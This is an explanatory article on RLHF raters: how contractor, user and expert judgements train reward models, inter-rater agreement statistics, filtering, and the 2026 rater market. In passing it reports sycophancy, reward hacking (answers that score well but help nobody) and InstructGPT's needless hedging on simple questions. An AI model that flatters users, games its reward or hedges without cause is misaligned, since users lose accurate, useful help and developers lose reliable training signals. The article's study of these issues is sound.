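# Who supplies human feedback to AI models: contractors, users and domain experts compared

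## The three groups of raters and how their judgements train a model

Human feedback means the judgements that people make about an AI model's answers and that developers then use to train the model. An assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT begins as a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. A program that only predicts text is not yet a usable assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, before any training on human feedback. It continues the phrase "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then drifts into the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

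Developers improve a model partly by asking people which of its answers are better. A rater is anyone whose judgement of an answer a developer records and uses. The three main groups of raters are paid contractors supplied by firms, the assistant's own users, and professionals in fields such as medicine, law and programming. These groups know different things about an answer and may want different things from it. Training adjusts the model to fit their judgements, so the choice of raters partly determines how the model behaves.

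### From a verdict to a trained assistant

Developers usually train a model on raters' judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a language model that can already follow a request, usually because it has been trained on example answers. A rater then makes a preference comparison, picking the better of two answers the model has produced to the same request. For example, suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen while on blood pressure tablets. Answer A is a friendly yes, two sentences long. Answer B is longer, warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and asks which tablets the person takes.

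Lambert's chapter *Preference Data*, in the same book, describes the common forms of the question. Many interfaces offer a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. An early project at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties. For training, the researchers used only which answer the rater preferred, not how strongly. Lambert points out that both answers may be wrong, and the preferred one may just be less wrong.

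People cannot rate every answer an assistant produces in training, so the developer fits a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which takes its name from the two statisticians who published it in 1952, connects scores to verdicts:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to choose A or B. If A scores one point higher, the chance that the rater chooses A is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. When A is one point ahead, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, and the less expected choice changes the scores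 more.

The formula has no term for the rater. If 73 of every 100 raters prefer the cautious answer in comparisons like the ibuprofen one, the best-fitting scores put B about one point ahead. If 73 of every 100 in a different pool prefer the friendly yes, the scores put A about one point ahead and fit the judgements equally well.

In the last step, the assistant answers new requests, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to the starting model, because otherwise it can learn to give answers that score well but help nobody. No human has to review the answers or scores, and the training reinforces whatever the raters rewarded, intentionally or not, even on requests that none of them read.

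RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert lists it beside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, as it can in much of mathematics and coding. "Direct alignment" algorithms skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons, but they need raters just as much. According to Lambert, preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. A program can't check raters' judgements of these qualities.

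### What each group can judge

Contractor raters are paid, usually through a vendor or an online platform, to judge answers to other people's requests. Crowd workers, the most loosely attached contractors, take short tasks after little screening. Contractors do not know who made a request or why, and they work from the developer's instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. A contractor whose instructions favour caution on medical questions will choose answer B about ibuprofen, whether or not they know anything about the drug.

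A deployed user, someone using the released product for their own purposes, does know. If a pharmacist has already cleared the combination, for example, the user may only want a quick confirmation and find B a nuisance. Users follow no rating instructions. Their feedback can be explicit, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers, or implicit, such as rephrasing the question. It is often noisy. For example, Lambert reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT offered him two answers with nearly the same content. Companies differ in whether they train on such choices or only use them to compare versions of a model.

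Users are weakest at judging whether an answer is correct. Someone who has to ask about ibuprofen will probably struggle to notice a wrong answer, and may well like it if it is friendly. Lambert mentions a question inspired by John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, about whether the person who wrote the request should also judge the answers. The worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

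Domain experts are raters whom a developer picks for a qualification or work experience in the subject of the answer. A physician can say whether B's warning is true and whether A's omission is dangerous, but knows no more than any contractor about the user's purpose. Most experts in this market are also contractors, working for the same vendors on similar terms, but they are hired for their expertise.

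### The InstructGPT project

The best-documented early example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built it from GPT-3, its general language model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. A screening test measured how well candidates recognised and handled sensitive requests and how often they agreed with the researchers.

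Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier models on OpenAI's website. The contractors wrote example answers for the first stage of training, which used about 13,000 prompts. For the reward model, they ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so this is an efficient way to collect them. The reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. After training, the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

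That result comes from the same kind of people whose preferences had trained the model. OpenAI also used raters who had produced no training data, and they liked InstructGPT about as much, but they came from the same vendors. Neither group had written the requests. Ouyang and colleagues concede that what a contractor inferred "from only reading the prompt" could differ from what the user meant. Contractors were told to infer the intention as well as they could and to skip a request when the task was very unclear. They could not see where the answer would be used. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so usually no second contractor would have checked for a misreading. When contractors did judge the same comparison, they agreed about 73% of the time.

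InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions. When the researchers asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, its reply began by denying that anyone could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they told contractors to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model learned to score hedged answers more highly. They did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with how reward models learn from ratings. The instructions also changed between stages. Contractors put helpfulness to the user first when they rated answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same person could favour different answers at each stage just by following the instructions.

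Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", the researchers name the contractors, themselves (because they wrote the instructions), and the customers who supplied the prompts. They do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

### The market for raters in 2026

The work once done by forty freelancers is now an industry. Mercor, a San Francisco start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. In November 2025 it paid over $1.5 million a day, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. Its recruits include doctors, lawyers and social workers, and Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as the clients.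 bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 are in the same business.

The shift from general raters to professionals was visible by September 2025. That month xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, laid off at least 500 of the people who trained its chatbot Grok, most of them "generalist AI tutors", and planned a tenfold increase in specialists, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). The Decoder's *xAI cuts 500 jobs* reports that just before the layoffs, the company made staff take skills tests to determine their future roles. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reports that this white-collar work kept growing through 2026. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to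 Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) (roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a long feature on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), traces the move to much more expensive judgements to a worry inside the industry that progress was about to level off. Chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still not reliable enough to be much use. Programming was the exception, because a computer can run code and check whether it works. A financial analysis or an advertisement has no such test, so the companies pay professionals to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a person or another language model can use to score an answer.

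The feature follows a copywriter under the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her work to ChatGPT and then found a job with Mercor. On her first project, several hundred people wrote the kind of requests users might make, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed checklist of what made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Nobody told her whose model she was training or what it was for. On her next project, which was closer to traditional rating, she scored conversations between a chatbot and real users on how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was right. Many of the users were apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

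Feedback work in 2026 includes comparing and scoring answers, writing example answers, and writing rubrics. A rubric brings in the expert's judgement earlier than a comparison does, and each criterion can count towards the score of every answer the model tries for a request, rather than just one pair.

General raters have not disappeared, and their pay is of a different order. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man in Britain who put questions to a model and judged the replies for correctness, conciseness and suitability, at a starting wage a few cents above the legal minimum. More than 5,000 people worked on a single Mercor project for Meta before the company ended it and offered them a similar one for less, according to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, a summary of reporting by Business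 Insider. (Mercor called the information inaccurate without saying which part.)

| Work | Hourly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General rating, Britain | $15 to start | AlgorithmWatch |
| General rating, Mercor projects for Meta | $21, then $16 | Briefly |
| Copywriting, through a recruiter for Mercor | from $45 | 凤凰网 |
| Software engineering | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physics | $170 | PYMNTS |
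| Civil rights law | up to $400 | PYMNTS |

The top figures come from recruiters' advertisements, which tend to present pay favourably. OpenTrain AI's *Civil Rights Attorney, BigLaw* (2026), a posting for a lawyer with a US licence, gives a range starting at $140. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, from AITraining.jobs, a job board that collects such postings, put the median advertised rate at $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, with most between $35 and $150. Rates also vary widely by platform. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists a median of $300 at Surge and $24 at Volga Partners for roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents. It is also unclear how many hours contractors work. Mercor's $4 million a day comes to about $130 for each of its 30,000 contractors, less than three hours' work at the job board's median rate.

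Lambert, writing from the buyer's side, describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. It might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the buyer can expect to throw out more data from the early batches than from the later ones. Raters for mathematics and coding are scarce enough that buyers must book them weeks ahead.

### Measuring agreement

A buyer seldom has an answer key to hold the ratings against, so a common check is whether raters agree with each other. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It flatters them, because two people who tossed coins would agree on half of all two-way choices. Cohen's kappa takes the luck out:

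kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. For example, two raters might agree on 73% of comparisons, each choosing A half the time and B half the time. By chance, they would both choose A in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of comparisons and both choose B in another 25%, so p_e is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.46.

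Kappa depends heavily on how evenly the verdicts are split. Suppose two physicians sort answers into safe and unsafe, and each calls 80% of them safe. Chance agreement rises to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and the same 73% raw agreement gives a kappa of only 0.16. Raw percentages from two different tasks are therefore hard to compare, even when they are similar. A high kappa does not prove that the judgements are good, since two raters who always pick the longer answer agree perfectly.

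On scales with more than two steps, a weighted form of kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, also corrects for chance and works with any number of raters, different kinds of scale, and data in which not everyone rated every item.

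## Agreement rates reported for the main preference datasets

Some of the earliest detailed agreement figures come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which OpenAI produced two years before InstructGPT. The researchers trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, using about 65,000 comparisons in which contractors chose the better of two summaries. In an earlier project, raters had liked summaries that the researchers thought poor. This time every rater was taught the researchers' standard, that a good summary should convey the post to someone who never sees it. The researchers also answered raters' questions in a chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers.

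Raters agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons and 73% of those in the main evaluation. On the subset that researchers judged most often, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points), and raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points). The researchers left out ties.

Ouyang and colleagues report that the screened contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The rate was 77.3% among a second group of contractors who took no screening test.

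Anthropic published no figure for agreement among its own raters. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared crowd workers with Anthropic's researchers on about 320 examples and found agreement of about 63%. They had chosen the crowd workers for the quality of their writing and did not filter them on agreement. They suspect the sample was poor, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students rate 720 items from the same dataset, with two students rating each item. The weighted kappa was 0.43.

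Newer datasets keep several judgements of each pair. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of answers, each judged by two ordinary crowd workers and two experts. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref. For Nvidia's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 US contractors hired through Scale AI scored answers one at a time for helpfulness and four other qualities. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added direct comparisons of the same answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 40,000 new comparisons from over 6,400 raters, some hired as specialists.

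| Source | Year | Who agreed with whom | Scale | Measure | Filtering | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Contractors with each other | Two-way | Raw agreement | Ties dropped | 72–73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Researchers with each other | Two-way | Raw agreement | Ties dropped | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Contractors with researchers, one subset | Two-way | Raw agreement | Ties dropped | 77% |
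| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Screened contractors | Ranking of 4–9 answers | Raw agreement | None reported | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Unscreened contractors | Ranking | Raw agreement | None reported | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | Crowd workers with researchers | Two-way | Raw agreement | Weakest preferences dropped | about 63% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 2025 | Students, on Anthropic's items | Five-point | Weighted kappa | None | 0.43 |
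| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | 2024 | Crowd workers and experts together | Five-point | Weighted kappa | None | 0.268 |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | 2024 | Contractors | Two five-point scores per pair | Weighted kappa | None | 0.389 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | 2024 | Contractors | Five-point score | Weighted kappa | Outliers and disputed items dropped | 0.791 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | Contractors | Six-point, no tie | Weighted kappa | None | 0.489 |
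| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | Contractors | Six-point, no tie | Weighted kappa | Outliers and disputed items dropped | 0.878 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | Contractors, including specialists | Six-point, no tie | Weighted kappa | Outliers and disputed items dropped | 0.890 |

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The figures in the table measure different things, so they do not show that raters agreed most on HelpSteer3 and least on MultiPref. If raters choose each answer equally often, the 72% from the summarization project corresponds to a kappa of 0.44, close to the students' 0.43. This conversion fails when raters give one verdict much more often than the other. In *PairPref* (2026), one rater accepted all 200 items and another accepted 199. Their raw agreement was 99.5%, but their kappa was 0 because two raters who accept items at those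 rates would agree that often by chance.

Agreement rates also depend a great deal on how ties are counted. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students could choose A, B or neither. Two students gave the same verdict 59% of the time and picked opposite answers 19% of the time. If "neither" counts as compatible with any verdict, agreement rises to 81%.

Agreement also depends on how different the two answers are. In the summarization project, it ranged from about 65% when the least proficient raters compared two summaries by the same model to about 85% when the best raters made the easiest comparisons. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes a website where visitors compare anonymous models, reports that two experts agreed on 89.8% of one set of comparisons and 79.4% of another. Larger differences between answers may also explain why InstructGPT's unscreened raters agreed more than its screened ones,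 a gap too big to be due to chance. The unscreened group supplied no training data and helped to evaluate finished models, some of which were much better than others. Ouyang and colleagues offer no explanation for the gap, and the figures do not show that screening makes raters worse.

### How filtering raises kappa

Filtering has the largest effect on reported agreement. The first batches of HelpSteer2 helpfulness scores had a kappa of 0.465. Nvidia and Scale AI then clarified the guidelines for awkward cases, such as unclear requests. They collected up to five scores per answer, kept the three closest together, and removed raters who consistently disagreed with the others. Kappa rose to 0.706, then to 0.791 after they dropped the roughly 10% of items on which the remaining scores still differed by more than two points. In total, they removed about half of the annotations. Zhang and colleagues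 kept all of them and got a kappa of 0.389 for the same dataset.

Clearer guidelines may well have improved the ratings, but keeping only the three closest scores raises kappa even if the ratings are no better. The published figures do not show how much each change contributed.

For the later preference labels, raters scored each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and discarded the pair if those three still spanned more than two points. For example, judgements of −3, −1, 2 and 3 leave −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair would be discarded. These steps removed 10% of pairs and raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. Another 22% had an average that rounded to zero because the raters had split. Removing those pairs too raised kappa to 0.878.

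Random ratings would produce nearly as high a kappa after filtering. Suppose three people rate every pair by rolling a die with one face for each of the six options. Their raw kappa is 0. Keeping only the pairs on which the three rolls land within two points of each other raises kappa to about 0.83, and also removing the pairs that average close to zero raises it to 0.86.

Dice rolls lose 72% of the pairs at the first step, whereas Nvidia's raters lost 10%. The 10% figure slightly overstates the raters' agreement because some pairs had as many as five judgements. Any five judgements on this scale include at least three on the same side, and those three are at most two points apart, so the pair is always kept. The raw kappa of 0.489 is a more informative measure of agreement.

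HelpSteer3's kappa of 0.890 was also calculated after this kind of filtering. Wang and colleagues compare it with 0.878 for 9,125 HelpSteer2 pairs, but a set of that size appears to include the pairs that average zero, and the earlier kappa with those pairs included was 0.843.

HelpSteer3 reports agreement for both specialists and general raters, but its scores do not establish that specialists agree with each other as much as generalists do. Raters for the science and mathematics pairs needed a relevant degree, and those for the programming pairs needed experience as software engineers. Kappa was 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.897 for programming and 0.896 for general requests. These scores were calculated after a filter that would make almost any three groups look alike.

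The multilingual pairs scored lower, at 0.857, probably because their raters, who came from a different vendor, gave milder verdicts. Weighted kappa compares the average squared gap between two raters with the gap expected by chance. Milder verdicts shrink the chance gap, so the same disagreement produces a lower score. A rough calculation from the published spreads puts the average squared gap at 0.83 for the multilingual pairs and 0.87 for general requests, so the two groups of raters were about equally close. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI, which supplied the other raters, may train its people, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgements.

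It is less clear whether filtering produces a better model. HelpSteer2 argues that noisy labels confuse a reward model. Its own reward model, trained on only 10,000 pairs, chose the better answer 88.8% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test, against 73.9% for the same base model trained on Anthropic's data. But the two datasets also differ in their requests and in the models that wrote the answers. Stiennon and colleagues tested filtering more directly on their own data and found that it generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones but still worth including, and leaving out raters with poor agreement did not help.

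### If disagreement is error

Dropping outliers makes sense if the outlying judgement is usually the wrong one. In the simplest model of this kind, every comparison has one right answer, and each rater finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so raw agreement is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

and solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

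Raters who agree 72% of the time would each be right 83% of the time. A majority of three is right when all three raters are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.92

An outsider who is also right 83% of the time would agree with the majority about 78% of the time, because the two agree when both are right (0.92 × 0.83) or both are wrong (0.08 × 0.17).

The summarization project had enough shared comparisons to check this prediction. Taking the majority label of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the predicted figure. Stiennon and colleagues still usually collected only one label per comparison, because they preferred to cover more comparisons.

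The rise from 72% agreement with a single rater to 77% with a majority of three suggests that on many disputed pairs, one side was clearly larger than the other. If everyone agreed on 44% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, raw agreement would still be 72%, but a majority of three would match an outside rater no more often than a single rater does.

But it doesn't show whether the smaller side was mistaken. Suppose there are no right answers and, on every pair, 17% of people prefer the less popular summary. The equations and the agreement rates they predict stay the same, but p is now the share of people who prefer the more popular summary.

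Summaries suit the error model because the researchers had defined a standard and trained raters to apply it. When researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, so many of their disagreements were probably oversights, although some researchers may have deferred to others. Raters are also inconsistent with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who repeated 75 comparisons after three days made the same choice 68% of the time.

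### If disagreement is taste

Most requests to an assistant have no defined standard. Zhang and colleagues examined the individual judgements behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including the HelpSteer2 judgements that Nvidia had filtered out. The requests in both datasets come mainly from real conversations with chatbots. They counted a pair as disputed if raters disagreed about which answer was better, leaving aside pairs that every rater called tied or only slightly different. By this definition, raters disputed 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

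To find out why, the researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | What divides the raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Each answer fits a different valid reading | 20% | 22% |
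| Length | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether safety is a reason to decline | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | One answer helps, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
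| Two kinds of refusal | How to decline or push back | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes that raters miss or weigh differently | 14% | 24% |

In some comparisons, it is hard to call a preference for either response a mistake. For example, a MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discussed the considerations in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. A HelpSteer2 user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database). One model introduced itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited.

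Zhang and colleagues conclude that taste or an unclear request influenced more than 75% of the disagreements, and that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than error. Their evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests, because they inferred the causes from the answers and did not ask the raters. Answers often differ in length even when raters agree, so a difference in length may not have caused a disagreement. Their list of causes has no category for carelessness, because the text of the answers can't show whether a rater skimmed them. The researchers also agreed only moderately when they classified the same pairs, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

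Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment also suggests that taste probably explains less than three quarters of the disagreement. Their students judged the same items twice, once by scoring each answer separately and once by choosing between the two. Overall agreement was similar in both formats, but the disagreements were largely on different items. The size of the disagreement on an item in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with its size in the other, and the sets of badly disputed items overlapped by about a quarter. If stable tastes had caused most of the disputes, more of them should have appeared in both formats. These measurements are noisy, however, because only two students judged each item.

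Even so, taste and unclear requests are common enough to matter for training. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, some on the majority labels and some on every individual judgement, and tested them on about 500 new pairs. They measured how decisively a model chose by the probability it gave to the answer it favoured. For the MultiPref model trained on majority labels, this probability averaged 79% on pairs where raters agreed, 80% on disputed pairs, and 82% where raters had strongly preferred opposite answers. In the Bradley-Terry formula, 80% means a lead of about 1.4 points, so RLHF would push the assistant as strongly towards one side of a dispute as towards an answer that everyone liked.

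Training on every judgement instead of majority labels made the model less decisive about all pairs, at 67% on agreed pairs and 66% on disputed ones. In principle, it could have helped the model tell the two apart, because majority labels hide the split, while the formula fits an even split by giving both answers the same score. On HelpSteer2, models were less decisive about disputed pairs than agreed ones, by about three percentage points after training on majority labels and four after training on every judgement. Using a small gap between scores to identify disputed pairs worked slightly worse than guessing.

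A reward model that predicts both an answer's average score and how much people's scores will vary was more successful. It predicted preferences about as well as the ordinary model, but it was still weak at detecting strongly disputed pairs. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, it reached 0.62 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

Replacing the human with an LLM judge, a language model that compares the answers, does not remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge that named a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that annotators disagreed on and 73% of those they agreed on.

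### Agreement as a check on quality

High agreement can come from shared mistakes. Bai and colleagues report that their crowd workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work. Raters who never click the links will make the same mistake, which violates the error model's assumption that mistakes are independent.

Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. MultiPref's agreement score of 0.268 could come from careless raters, nearly equal answers, requests that touch on safety, or the mixing of two pools of raters. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that two experts judging the same pair of answers gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time, so separating the pools would not leave a consistent group of experts.

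Agreement is more useful within a single project, where the task, scale and raters stay much the same. A sudden fall can show that new instructions are confusing or that a new group of raters reads them differently. Agreement can miss a gradual change that all the raters share. To guard against this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between human summaries and those of one fixed model in most batches. How often raters preferred each stayed roughly constant.

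Developers need to know raters' reasons to tell mistakes from differences in taste. Nvidia asked every HelpSteer3 rater to explain their choice in 10 to 50 words. If one rater writes that an answer is too long and another writes that its dates are wrong, the developer can check the dates.

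## Contractors, experts and researchers rating the same answers

Having contractors and experts rate the same answers makes it easier to tell whether their preferences differ. Agreement rates from separate datasets can't show this, because the requests, answers and scales also differ. Even with shared answers, the ratings don't show which group is right. If physicians prefer a cautious answer about ibuprofen and crowd workers prefer a friendly one, the physicians may know more about the drug or may just like caution. Determining which answer is better requires a standard independent of both groups.

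Disagreement between pools is hard to interpret without knowing how often members of the same pool disagree. *VisionArena* (2024) reports both for a website where visitors compare two models' answers to questions about images. Three PhD students relabelled 100 of the visitors' comparisons. Leaving out ties, visitors and students agreed 72% of the time, and students agreed with each other 77% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 56% and 59%. Visitors and students therefore disagreed only three to five percentage points more often than students disagreed with each other.

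*Chatbot Arena* ran a similar check with graduate students, who looked up facts and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. Visitors agreed with individual students 73% to 83% of the time, somewhat less often than the students agreed with each other. Both groups usually preferred the stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, but visitors did so less often. Against Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, visitors chose GPT-4-Turbo 81% of the time, compared with 87% and 89% for the two students. *Chatbot Arena* attributes most of the gap to visitors overlooking factual errors. That is plausible, but the visitors had written the requests, so some of their votes may reflect purposes the students couldn't see.

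### Crowd workers and experts in MultiPref

MultiPref allows the same comparison on a much larger scale. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair of answers. According to *ResponseRank*, the dataset covers 5,323 prompts and 227 raters. Jha reanalysed these judgements to find out how much the choice of rater pool matters.

The first difficulty is that the two experts split on half the pairs, so their recorded preference on those pairs depends on the rule for handling splits. Jha's first ranking resolved splits by putting A ahead of B and B ahead of a tie. Suppose one expert chose A, the other chose B, and both crowd workers chose B. Under this rule, the experts count as preferring A and the pair counts as a reversal, although three of the four raters chose B.

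| How a split pool counts | Pools' verdicts differ | Pools name opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before B before tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| B before tie before A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A before tie before B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |
| Always as a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Pair left out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |

Jha's main result avoids these rules by using only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. Experts and crowd workers gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs. They picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, and on another 14.4% one group picked a winner while the other called a tie.

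Jha describes 9.2% as a floor, because pairs with unanimous pools are probably easier to judge. The lower figure in the table, 2.5%, is the same 265 or so reversals divided by all 10,461 pairs instead of the 2,885 where both pools were unanimous. In the other pairs, at least one pool was split, so a unanimous expert pool could not reverse a unanimous crowd.

Much of this disagreement could also arise without any difference between the pools. Imagine that all four raters come from one pool. On every pair of answers, each rater gives the most popular verdict with probability 0.66 and each of the other two verdicts with probability 0.17. Two raters then agree about as often as MultiPref's experts do:

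0.66² + 0.17² + 0.17² = 0.49

When the four raters are split at random into two pairs and the members of each pair agree, the pairs give different verdicts 21% of the time. If the most popular verdict is a win for one answer, the pairs name opposite winners 10% of the time. The corresponding figures in Jha's comparison of experts with crowd workers are 23.6% and 9.2%.

Real comparisons vary in difficulty, which lowers the figures expected by chance. If everyone agreed on a quarter of the pairs and guessed on the rest, those figures would be about 17% and 6%. The pools may therefore differ, but by much less than the raw percentages suggest. Regrouping MultiPref's raters into mixed teams, each with one crowd worker and one expert, would measure the difference directly, but Jha does not report that check.

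Jha repeated the analysis on MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 questions on subjects from creative writing to mathematics, introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The two pools were the MT-Bench researchers and the experts they recruited, mostly graduate students. On the 246 items where each pool was unanimous, the pools reached different verdicts 30.5% of the time and picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time, or on only 21 items.

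A small test at Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, also found that rater pools differed mostly over ties. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared the company's trained internal raters with raters hired from the general public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of answers from one Baichuan model. They gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%, or about nine pairs. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a tie where the other saw a winner. The main text calls the internal group "domain experts", but the appendix describes them as highly educated staff who had been through several rounds of rating training, so the comparison is more about training in the task than knowledge of a subject.

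### Why the model rankings stayed the same

Despite these differences, experts and crowd workers ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order, and MT-Bench's two rater pools also agreed on the order of its models. A ranking depends on each model's average win rate, so reversals in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model appears in 1,000 comparisons and the pools pick opposite winners in 92 of them. If 50 of those reversals help the model and 42 hurt it, its win rate changes by only 0.8 percentage points.

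In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, so chance should produce shifts of roughly one point. The larger shifts suggest that the two groups' preferences differ somewhat, although the rule for split votes may explain part of the difference.

Two neighbouring models change places when the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between their win rates. Jha puts the standard deviation of that difference at 2.6 points. Ten models spread evenly over the range that MultiPref's six models cover would be 2.2 points apart. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, each neighbouring pair then has about a 20% chance of swapping. With nine such pairs, the chance of at least one swap is

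1 − 0.80⁹ = 0.87

or 0.86 without rounding. For twenty models, the estimate is 0.9997.

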